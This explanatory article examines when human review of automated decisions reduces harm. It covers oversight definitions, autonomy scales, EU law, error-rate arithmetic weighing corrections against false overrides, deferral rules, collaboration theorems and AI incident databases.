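# Human involvement, machine final decisions and AI failure: when human oversight reduces harm

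## What it means for a person or a machine to decide

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a person the power to approve an automated system's outputs, to watch it work and step in, or to undo its actions afterwards. Banks, hospitals, carmakers and public agencies use some version of it, and European Union law requires it for certain uses. The versions have similar names but differ in what the person can change, and therefore in how much harm the person can prevent when the system is wrong.

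A welfare agency might use a model to score benefit claims for fraud risk, and the model might wrongly flag an honest claimant whose income varies from month to month. The same mistake could then be handled in three ways, depending on how the agency set up the system. If the system only advises, a caseworker sees the flag, reads the file and decides whether to stop the payment. If the system acts under supervision, it suspends the payment itself, while a supervisor monitors suspensions as they happen and can cancel any of them. If the system decides alone, the claimant finds out when the payment doesn't arrive.

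In the advisory arrangement, which engineers call human-in-the-loop, a person approves or carries out each output before it takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop system, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In a human-out-of-the-loop system, nobody reviews the output or can stop it in time.

These labels conflate whether a person is involved with who takes the final decision. The final decision is the step after which an output takes effect without further approval. A caseworker can be involved without deciding anything. If the agency sends her 300 flags a day, shows her the score but not the income records behind it, and asks her to justify every flag she clears, she will mostly click "confirm", and a person will formally have approved each suspension. In the fully automatic version, staff chose the data, wrote the rules and set the score at which payments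 stop, but nobody looked at this claimant's case.

The two arrangements also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. In the advisory arrangement, payments continue to honest and dishonest claimants alike if the caseworker doesn't act, while in the watched arrangement every wrongful suspension stands unless the supervisor steps in.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) mathematically define the difference between a person being present and making a decision. They treat the person as the oracle in an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory in which a program sends questions to an outside source, the oracle, at certain steps and continues with the answers. A question counts as a "real query" only if the computation can branch at that point and more than one final output remains possible afterwards. The power to halt the program does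 not count, since halting produces no output.

Three kinds of arrangement follow from that definition. Under "trivial monitoring" the program makes no real queries, so it computes a fixed function of its input and the person can only keep it from finishing. Under "endpoint action" it makes exactly one query and returns the person's answer as its output. Under "involved interaction" it may make any number of queries. The paper's example is a route planner. A driver who can only take or ignore a single suggested route is a trivial monitor, while one who chooses between the fastest and the most fuel-efficient route acts at the endpoint. A driver who answers a series of questions about the trip, and may end up taking a train instead, is involved.

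The scheme covers a case that the usual labels miss, where a person may sign off every output yet be unable to produce a different one. But it probably gives too little weight to the stop button, which Chiodo and colleagues grant can be crucial for safety. If a program is deciding whether to suspend a payment, halting it lets the payment continue, which is the same outcome as deciding not to suspend. But when the decision is how much of a drug to give, someone still has to find the right dose after halting the program.

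### Levels of autonomy

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, classifies cases for the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm and near misses involving AI. Its scale in the database's *CSETv1 Charts* has three levels of autonomy. At level 1, the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight. At level 2, it acts by itself, but a person actively observes it and can override it in real time by replacing its output with another decision. At level 3, it makes suggestions and a person actively chooses whether to proceed.

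Emergency care offers an example of each level. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) describes a model that classes a patient as ineligible for emergency care in an overcrowded hospital. If the classification bars the patient automatically, the system is at level 1. If staff monitor the output and immediately override it when they judge it wrong, the system is at level 2. If a nurse must approve or override the output before anything happens, the system is at level 3. The guide calls the nurse's position "human-over-the-loop", so the names for these levels are far from standard.

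The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses four levels of autonomy in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022). It adapted them from aviation research of the 1980s. The OECD splits CSET's level 3 in two, according to whether the system can act at all. CSET also numbers its levels in the opposite order, with level 1 as the most autonomous.

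| OECD level | When the system acts | Example | Closest CSET level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-action autonomy (human support) | Never; the person uses or ignores the output at will | A sales forecast that a manager reads | 3 |
| Low (human-in-the-loop) | If the person agrees | Credit scoring for bank loans | 3 |
| Medium (human-on-the-loop) | Unless the person vetoes | Software that helps run a factory | 2 |
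| High (human-out-of-the-loop) | Without human involvement | AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go | 1 |

The credit-scoring row is less certain than it looks. The framework rates such a system low on autonomy, but the slides from its launch, the OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), rate credit scoring medium, with a human on the loop. Members of the public also disagreed when the OECD surveyed them about seven systems. Across 151 complete answers, their average consistency on the level of autonomy was 56 percent, with three answers to choose from. The 26 people who classified the credit scorer did not largely agree with one another, unlike the 28 who classified AlphaGo Zero.

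The OECD's explanation is that technical criteria require more information about a system than the public usually has. Another likely reason is that the same model can be used with different amounts of human involvement. One bank may let a loan officer weigh a model's score against other facts, while another uses the same model to reject everyone below a cut-off. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, can choose how much autonomy to grant an agent without changing its capabilities. A level therefore describes a deployment, and a product's name is not enough to assign one.

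Definitions also differ on when people must be able to override a system. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalog for assessing AI applications, classifies a fraud detector as human-on-the-loop as long as people can override its decisions afterwards. CSET requires an observer who can override in real time. If the welfare agency suspends a payment automatically and reverses the mistake a week later, the system counts as human-on-the-loop under the guideline but fully autonomous under CSET's definition. Anyone who compares failures across levels of human involvement has to know which definition the coders used.

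### Failure and harm

An algorithm failure is a wrong, biased or missing output or action, whether or not it harms anyone. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) uses the term AI harm only where a clear chain of events links the harm to the system's behavior and the harm would not have occurred without that behavior. It also separates harm events, in which harm definitely occurred, from near misses, in which harm was imminent but did not occur. The flag on the honest claimant is a failure as soon as the model produces it. The case is a near miss at worst if the caseworker clears the flag in time, but it becomes a harm event if the payment stops.

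Hoffmann and Frase recount how the Dutch Tax Authority's risk model for childcare benefits wrongly labeled thousands of families as fraudsters, a disproportionate number of them immigrants. The families lost their payments, and thousands fell into debt.

Reviewing a model's outputs can reduce the harm from its errors, but it doesn't prevent the errors themselves. If a model wrongly flags 100 honest claimants in a month and caseworkers clear 60 of them, 40 people lose money instead of 100, but the model has still been wrong 100 times. It will be wrong about as often next month unless someone uses the corrections to improve it. The OECD notes that operators may help train systems that use active learning, a method in which the model learns from answers that people supply. Review also cannot catch errors that produce no output to check, such as fraud that the model fails to flag when caseworkers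 see only flagged claims.

The claimant may notice the mistake and appeal, which is a different kind of human intervention from oversight. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the "AI subject", the person affected by a system's use, from the "AI actor", the organization that provides or deploys it. An appeal leaves the subject to repair harm that has already begun, while oversight is the actor's job and can happen earlier.

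Because failure and harm can occur separately, they need different remedies. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 incidents and listed AI failures (errors, malfunctions, bias) separately from failures of human oversight, in which the collaboration between person and machine breaks down. She argues that performance standards and testing can reduce AI failures but do not address the overseer's limits. She adds that the two kinds of failure often occur together, so a single incident can belong to both categories.

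### Why people expected oversight to work, and an early objection

The hope behind human oversight is that people and machines fail at different things, so the two together should do better than either alone if each does what it is best at. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* traces the idea to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts, working on air traffic control, listed what "men are best at" and what "machines are best at". He credited people with perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks without tiring, computing, and doing many things at once.

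Parts of the list are out of date, since software now recognizes many patterns better than people do, but people still apply the reasoning behind it. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes they make with AI, on the assumption that experienced engineers will catch the AI's mistakes.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, raised the classic objection in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She observed that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, yet leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then mostly monitors the system and takes over when something goes wrong. People are bad at monitoring, and Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even a highly motivated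 person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also get worse at taking over, because skills decay without practice and they rarely run the plant by hand until it is behaving abnormally.

She also argues that an operator cannot check each decision as it is made if the computer was installed because it decides faster or better than a person, using more information than a person can take in. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Better software makes this worse, because the operator sees fewer errors and gets less practice at spotting them.

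Bainbridge wrote about process control, where one operator watches continuous machinery. A caseworker has more time and can form an independent opinion, so Bainbridge's objection applies most strongly when the machine acts by itself and the person only watches. When the machine only advises, a related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Both problems can be remedied. Aviation has decades of experience with them, and The Straits Times mentions two of its practices: training pilots in how each mode of automation can fail, and having them fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills.

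### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organization relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

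Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines on the article that a token human gesture does not take a decision outside it, and that the reviewer needs both the authority and the competence to change the decision. If any human involvement were enough, an agency could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to click "confirm".

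The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 dealt with another way around Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in granting or refusing a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The judges also reasoned that ruling otherwise would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would fall outside Article 22 and the lender, though covered by it, could not explain how the score was calculated.

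Legally, then, the credit score that the OECD classified once as human-in-the-loop and once as human-on-the-loop can itself be the decision. This depends on how the lender behaves rather than on the loan officer's formal role. The ruling does not specify how often a lender must depart from the score for its staff to count as deciding.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary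 competence, training and authority.

These rules do not generally require a person to make the final decision. A system can satisfy Article 14 if the person monitoring it has the means to intervene. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law lifts that rule for policing or border control. Chiodo and colleagues object that Articles 22 and 14 both only partly account for the range of possible arrangements. The objection has force because the power to stop a system and the power to choose a different outcome both count as oversight under Article 14, yet protect people to different degrees.

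Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the act in July 2026, citing delays in technical standards and national authorities. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a reprint of the official text. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, including creditworthiness checks and decisions on public benefits. For AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, so a welfare agency that already uses a model to grant or revoke benefits could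 run it unchanged until then.

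## When review should lower the error rate, in theory

A reviewer who can change a machine's outputs affects the number of errors in two ways. She turns some wrong outputs into right decisions, and she turns some right outputs into wrong ones. Three numbers determine which effect is larger. The machine's error rate, e, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The correction rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer turns into right decisions. The false override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that she turns into wrong decisions. The errors left after review are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

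error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review therefore lowers the error rate only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. Solving for e gives a break-even point of f / (d + f). If the machine's error rate is below that, review adds more errors than it removes.

Suppose a caseworker corrects 45 percent of a model's mistakes and wrongly overturns 3 percent of its right decisions. (The values are only illustrative, since measured correction rates vary widely.) Over 10,000 decisions, the results depend on how good the model is:

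| Machine error rate | Wrong outputs | Corrected | Newly introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 270 | 820 (8.2%) |
| 6.25% | 625 | 281 | 281 | 625 (6.25%) |
| 1% | 100 | 45 | 297 | 352 (3.5%) |

The caseworker is equally careful in every row, but a better model leaves her fewer mistakes to fix and more correct decisions she could wrongly overturn. Her review therefore removes 180 errors in the top row and adds 252 in the bottom row.

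Equivalently, review lowers the error rate when corrections make up more than half of the overrides that change whether a decision is right. At a 10 percent model error rate, 450 of 720 such overrides are corrections, but at 1 percent only 45 of 342 are. An agency could therefore find out whether its reviewers help by auditing the cases they changed, even if it doesn't know the model's overall error rate.

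*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists three increasingly demanding aims: handover, error detection, and synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Its account of synergy mentions reducing the risks that people introduce. But the arithmetic shows that false overrides matter even if the only aim is to detect errors.

### When some errors cost more

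An error count gives every error equal weight, even though some do more harm than others. If caseworkers see only flagged claims, an uncorrected machine error stops an honest family's income, while a false override lets a dishonest claim through. Suppose the uncorrected error does ten times as much harm as the false override, and only 1 percent of flags are wrong. Without review, the average harm per flag, measured in false overrides, is 0.01 × 10 = 0.10. With review, it is 0.0055 × 10 + 0.0297, or about 0.085. The caseworker's review more than triples the number of errors but reduces the harm, and her break-even point falls from 6.25 percent to about 0.7 percent.

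At a 1 percent error rate, the reviewer is worth having whenever a machine error does more than 6.6 times as much harm as a false override, before counting her time. The gain per flag is only 1.5 percent of the harm from a false override, so it disappears if the time spent checking a flag is a larger loss than that.

A reviewer's mistakes can also do more harm than the ones she prevents. If software correctly marks a tumor and a radiologist dismisses it, that error may be far more harmful than the unnecessary biopsies she prevents. Anyone deciding whether to add a reviewer has to judge how much harm each kind of mistake does and who suffers it, because accuracy figures don't measure either.

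### Skill, suspicion and shared mistakes

The two rates depend on how good the reviewer is at the task and on how she treats advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, model a yes-or-no decision in which a person forms a judgment and then sees the machine's. If they agree, she keeps her answer. If they disagree, she may switch. Let p be the chance that her own judgment is right, h the chance that she follows right advice against her own view, and a the chance that she follows wrong advice. Their accuracy formula then implies

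d = p(1 − a) and f = (1 − p)(1 − h)

Suppose a caseworker is right 80 percent of the time on her own. When she and the machine disagree, she follows its advice 60 percent of the time if it is right and 40 percent of the time if it is wrong. She then corrects 48 percent of the machine's errors (a correction rate of 0.48) and overturns 8 percent of its correct decisions (a false override rate of 0.08). Her break-even point is about 14 percent, so her review lowers the error rate only if the machine is wrong more often than that.

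Telling her to trust the model less would lower both a and h, so she would correct more mistakes but also spoil more right decisions. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory, a method for analyzing how people pick out signals from noise, to separate sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily she reports an error given the same evidence. Training that only makes reviewers more suspicious changes their response bias, while better evidence or more knowledge of how the model fails can improve their sensitivity.

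To minimize errors in a yes-or-no task, a reviewer should override the machine only if her evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely when the output is wrong as when it is right, where e is the machine's error rate. That threshold is 9 at a 10 percent error rate and 99 at 1 percent. A reviewer who followed this rule would not add errors on average, but she would rarely override a very accurate model.

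Berger and colleagues' formula assumes that the person and the machine err independently. If they tend to err on the same cases, the correction rate is lower than the person's overall accuracy suggests. For example, a model might be wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, and a caseworker judging alone might be wrong on 200. If their errors are independent, she is right on about 80 of the model's 100 mistakes. If her mistakes include all of the model's, she corrects none of them, though she is still right on 80 percent of all claims.

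Human and AI errors overlap somewhat in Berger and colleagues' own data, which cover ten sets of decisions on tasks such as identifying skin cancer, detecting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases. Their averages imply that people judging alone were right in about 73 percent of the cases the AI got right and 57 percent of those it got wrong. After seeing the AI's advice, people kept a right answer against wrong advice 80 percent of the time but adopted right advice against their own view only 34 percent of the time. Under the break-even condition, these rates give roughly 10 corrections and 14 false overrides per 100 decisions. The estimate is rough because it pools very different tasks, but it suggests that people with advice were on average less accurate than the AI alone.

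Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the condition in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected answers to 3,957 questions from tasks such as spotting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Committees of three people were right where Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions, and wrong where it was right on 15.5 percent. If the committee's answer always replaces the model's, these shares are e·d and (1 − e)·f. Letting the committee decide everything would therefore lower accuracy from 65.3 to 62.5 percent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the committee or the model had it would raise accuracy to 78.0 percent.

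Human errors were still less correlated with Sonnet's (0.41) than those of a second model, Google's Gemini, were (0.60). This favors using a person as the check, but help from an AI can weaken that advantage. When people saw candidate answers from Sonnet, they were right in 20.6 percent of the cases Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7 percent. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between conditions do not establish cause.

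A further difficulty is that the person may not know how good the machine is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study someone who estimates an unknown quantity and also sees a machine's estimate. They ask when she can combine the two by a rule that never does worse than her own estimate, and sometimes does better, for every level of machine quality she considers possible. In their basic model, with normally distributed errors, such a rule exists if the machine's estimate is known to be at least somewhat informative and the two sets of errors are not positively correlated. With a positive correlation, it exists only if

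γ < δ · n

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that she considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the machine's estimate and the truth, and n is the share of the variance in her own signal that is noise. The more the errors overlap, the better the machine or the worse the person must be for a safe combination to exist. If she knew exactly how the machine's estimates relate to hers and to the truth, any new information in them would help.

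Byun and Wilder also compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The first correlation is probably high partly because an unlikely event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. A contrarian prompt roughly halved the correlation for future events and made it negative for the survey experiments, but the combined forecast improved only slightly. The other prompts changed the correlation little, and some raised it.

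The overlap can also be estimated from past cases. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) builds a statistical model of how human and machine classifications combine, allowing for the different ways people and algorithms express confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts this approach and learns the correlation between human and machine answers, which requires cases where both answers and the truth are on record.

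### Rare errors and too little time

The table of 10,000 decisions held the correction rate at 45 percent as the model improved, but the rate would probably fall. People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who label images or records answer "negative" more often when positive cases are scarce. Labelers who see similarly few positives can come to make the same mistakes, so adding a second or third reviewer helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

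People also check a machine less closely when it is reliable. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when an automated system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. But in the experiment reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, reliability had no significant overall effect on how well people rejected wrong advice, though more reliable automation did make them worse at it when the system was highly transparent about its reasoning.

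Reviewers who trust a good machine should at least make fewer false overrides. They do rely on it more, but less than its reliability warrants, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, so they still override correct outputs too often. Suppose, as the model's error rate drops to 1 percent, the caseworker's correction rate falls to 20 percent and her false override rate to 0.5 percent. Out of 10,000 decisions, she then corrects 20 errors and introduces about 50. The damage is much smaller than in the table, but the agency would still make fewer mistakes without her.

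*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses the prevalence effect to answer the objection that supervision will get easier as models improve. Checking very accurate output can take more effort if the remaining errors are harder to find.

The effect of time pressure depends on how the reviewer responds to it. A caseworker with 300 flags and an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If she examines a random third of them properly and confirms the rest unread, d and f both fall to a third of what they were. The break-even point doesn't change, but the net benefit or harm of review shrinks to a third. If she skims all of them, she may miss most of the mistakes that take work to find and still overturn right decisions that look odd at first glance, which would raise the break-even point. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch a system's errors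 when it has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and their shift is ending. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* lists overload, complexity and fatigue as conditions that worsen over-reliance.

### Deferral

An organization can use deferral, a rule that sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the machine. Some breast-screening programs have done this. A model that is far below the break-even point overall can be far above it on a subset of cases.

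Suppose that 100 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. A model flags 90 of them, along with 90 honest claims. It is wrong about 100 claims, or 1 percent, but half of its flags are wrong. If the caseworker who corrects 45 percent of the model's errors and reverses 3 percent of its correct decisions reviews every claim, total errors rise to 352. If she reviews only the flags, she clears about 40 honest claimants and wrongly releases about 3 fraudulent claims. Errors then fall to about 62, including the 10 fraudulent claims that the model didn't flag for her review.

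Deferral needs a signal of which outputs are likely to be wrong, usually the machine's confidence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes a version in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. The machine acts on the answer if the set has only one, and a person chooses if it has several.

Whether review lowers the error rate can depend on how well the model's confidence identifies its errors. Imagine that the model is wrong on 100 of 10,000 cases, and that the agency can send only 500 of the 10,000 to the same caseworker. If the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 500 least confident cases contain about 5 errors. She corrects 2 and adds 15, so the total rises from 100 to 113. If those 500 cases instead contain 60 errors, she corrects 27 and adds 13, and the total falls from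 100 to 86. The other 40 errors take effect without review because the model was more confident in those cases.

Two almost equally accurate systems can therefore need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent.

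Shi and colleagues tested how much of the gap between 65 and 78 percent accuracy such rules could recover. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and pairing of people with models, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the people or the model, whichever was better. The confidence signals were weak. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

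Rescaling the confidence scores to match actual accuracy did not reliably help. A model that assigns 65 percent confidence to every answer and is right 65 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its scores to choose which cases to send to a person because they are all the same.

Even a good signal is useful only if the person does better than the machine on the cases she receives, and that depends partly on what she is shown. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of 122 low-confidence items, so its confidence picked out difficult cases. But showing people its two leading answers helped them only when it was right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports better results on low-confidence fact-checking cases from showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where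 the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong.

Disagreement can also trigger review. In the method that Berger and colleagues recommend, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides the cases on which they disagree. If the judgments are independent and each person is right with probability p, the correction rate is p² and the false override rate is (1 − p)². For people who are right 80 percent of the time, these rates are 0.64 and 0.04, compared with 0.80 and 0.20 if one person replaced the AI's answer with her own. Requiring two people to overrule the AI loses some corrections but prevents most false overrides, and the break-even AI error rate falls from 20 to about 6 percent.

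Using existing human and AI judgments, Berger and colleagues calculated that the method would have beaten ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points when pooled. But a second person had to decide between 22 and 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. And where the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. If machine errors do much more harm than false overrides, ordinary advice could still be safer.

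### The "no free lunch" theorem

All these rules work in some settings and fail in others. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this is unavoidable if the rule uses only each party's stated probabilities. They consider yes-or-no questions on which two or more agents, human or machine, give calibrated probabilities, meaning that among the cases to which an agent assigns 70 percent, 70 percent turn out to be "yes". A collaboration strategy is any fixed, non-random rule that turns these probabilities into an answer. They call it reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every possible setting.

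That is a low bar, since the strategy only has to do no worse than the worst member of the team. Even so, the theorem shows that every reliable strategy must always follow the same agent, except when another agent is completely certain. If the agent it follows is split 50–50, the strategy may pick either answer, but it must pick the same one every time. Averaging the agents' probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the more confident agent all fail in some settings.

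A small example, built by the method of their proof, shows how. A caseworker and a model each estimate the chance that a claim is honest, for 64 claims:

| Claims | Truth | Caseworker's estimate | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fraudulent | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | Honest | 40% | 100% |
| 27 | Honest | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | Fraudulent | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | Honest | 100% | 40% |
| 27 | Honest | 90% | 100% |

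The caseworker and the model are both calibrated. The caseworker gives five claims a 40 percent chance of being honest, and two of them are. She gives thirty claims a 90 percent chance, and 27 of them are honest. Acting alone, she makes five mistakes, and so does the model. Averaging their estimates gives 65 percent for all six fraudulent claims, so the average accepts every claim and makes six mistakes. Following the more confident party leads to the same six mistakes. On the fraudulent claims, the party who says 90 percent is always wrong, but no one can tell that from the two estimates alone.

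When a calibrated agent is 90 percent confident, it is right nine times out of ten overall, but not necessarily in the cases where the other party disagrees. A calibrated agent that is 100 percent confident is always right, even in those cases. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. Such a reviewer has a false override rate of zero, so by the break-even condition she helps however rarely she finds an error. But people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, and then review is no longer guaranteed to help.

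People and machines may still do better together, because the theorem concerns guarantees across all conceivable settings, including contrived ones like the 64 claims. A particular hospital or bank may be nothing like the worst case. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no questions scored by the number of right answers. If the score is squared error, averaging the probabilities is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst agent. Peng and colleagues leave open the case of questions with more than two answers. They attribute successful collaboration to independent judgments or to data on how the parties' predictions relate to each other and to the true outcomes. They favor collecting the data, since nobody can ensure that a person and an algorithm err independently.

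### Formal models of oversight and loss

The break-even condition assumes that the reviewer can change an output. In the classification by Chiodo and colleagues, she can do this under endpoint action and involved interaction, but under trivial monitoring she can only stop the program.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction, in which the program can consult a person repeatedly, has the greatest potential for safety. It lets a given person and machine solve the most problems, and each question reveals something about an otherwise opaque computation. It can also make the person's task manageable. For example, a person can practically answer twenty yes-or-no questions, but not make the mathematically equivalent single choice from more than a million options.

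Chiodo and colleagues model the person as a fixed function that answers instantly. They do not assume that the answers are right, so their classification describes what an arrangement permits rather than how well it works. More questions also create more chances for error. Someone who answers each of twenty questions correctly with a probability of 98 percent, independently, gets all twenty right only about two thirds of the time. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue and bias can build up over a long interaction. They also note that a longer exchange makes the process easier to explain but makes it harder to establish whose input caused a bad result. Measurement is still needed to find out how well people answer and which type of arrangement a deployed system really has, because a person may answer many questions that make no difference to the output.

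Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, start from the loss instead. They split the expected loss per decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm given the level of automation A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. Oversight affects the middle factor. If every failed output that takes effect does harm, that factor is the share of failures that nobody stops, or 1 − d in the notation used above.

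Srivastava and Sah use illustrative figures for a lender that decides 1,000 credit applications a month. Failures occur in 3 percent of decisions, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. With high automation, 85 percent of failures take effect, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human review, only 15 percent take effect, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. If the review costs $100,000, the lender is $950,000 better off.

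The calculation has no term for false overrides because it assumes that harm occurs only when the system fails. Under that assumption, a reviewer never does harm, no matter how many sound decisions she reverses. If the lender's reviewers also overturned 3 percent of the 970 sound decisions, they would make about 29 new mistakes a month. If each of these mistakes cost more than about $33,000, the net benefit of review would disappear.

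Another assumption is that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah note that this may be false, since a company might test a fully automatic system more thoroughly, or a system that handles more decisions might encounter more unusual cases. The formula gives the loss per decision, so total harm also depends on the number of decisions. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency receives three times as many applications because of AI. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but the agency still approves 50 percent more harmful applications than before.

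The model also implies that reducing one factor has more effect when the other two are large, so oversight helps most where failures are common and severe. Srivastava and Sah claim that organizations spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight, but they offer no spending data. They also infer a 98 percent probability of failure for Knight Capital, a US trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They base this figure on that loss and an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million, but a single event cannot establish a probability.

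Srivastava and Sah leave the central quantity, how quickly harm rises with automation, to future research. Estimating it would require a count of the deployments from which the failures came, and records of failures that someone caught before they took effect. They expect to find this data in the audit records of the organizations that run the systems, rather than in public incident databases alone.

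## What collections of AI incidents show

Public collections of AI incidents hold thousands of cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did, and some of them record how much the system was doing by itself. The collections leave out the decisions that went well and most of the mistakes that a reviewer caught. When the cases are sorted by whether a person or the system made the final decision, one group may therefore be larger simply because more decisions were made that way.

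### How the databases collect cases

Three collections supply most of the data. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that opened in November 2020, takes submissions from the public and specialists and groups reports about the same event into one record. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository is also curated by hand, and it includes controversies as well as harm. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news articles into events and also covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not.

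The number of incidents depends heavily on which collection is used. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three and removed hazards and duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The two hand-curated databases supplied 2,872 of these, and the OECD monitor supplied the other 6,129. Even the curated databases overlap only partly. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with only six in both.

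Incidents also vary in scale. Allmendinger and colleagues count a harmful event or continuing episode, together with any lawsuits and investigations that follow, as one incident. A car crash that injures one person therefore counts the same as a benefits scandal that ruins thousands of families.

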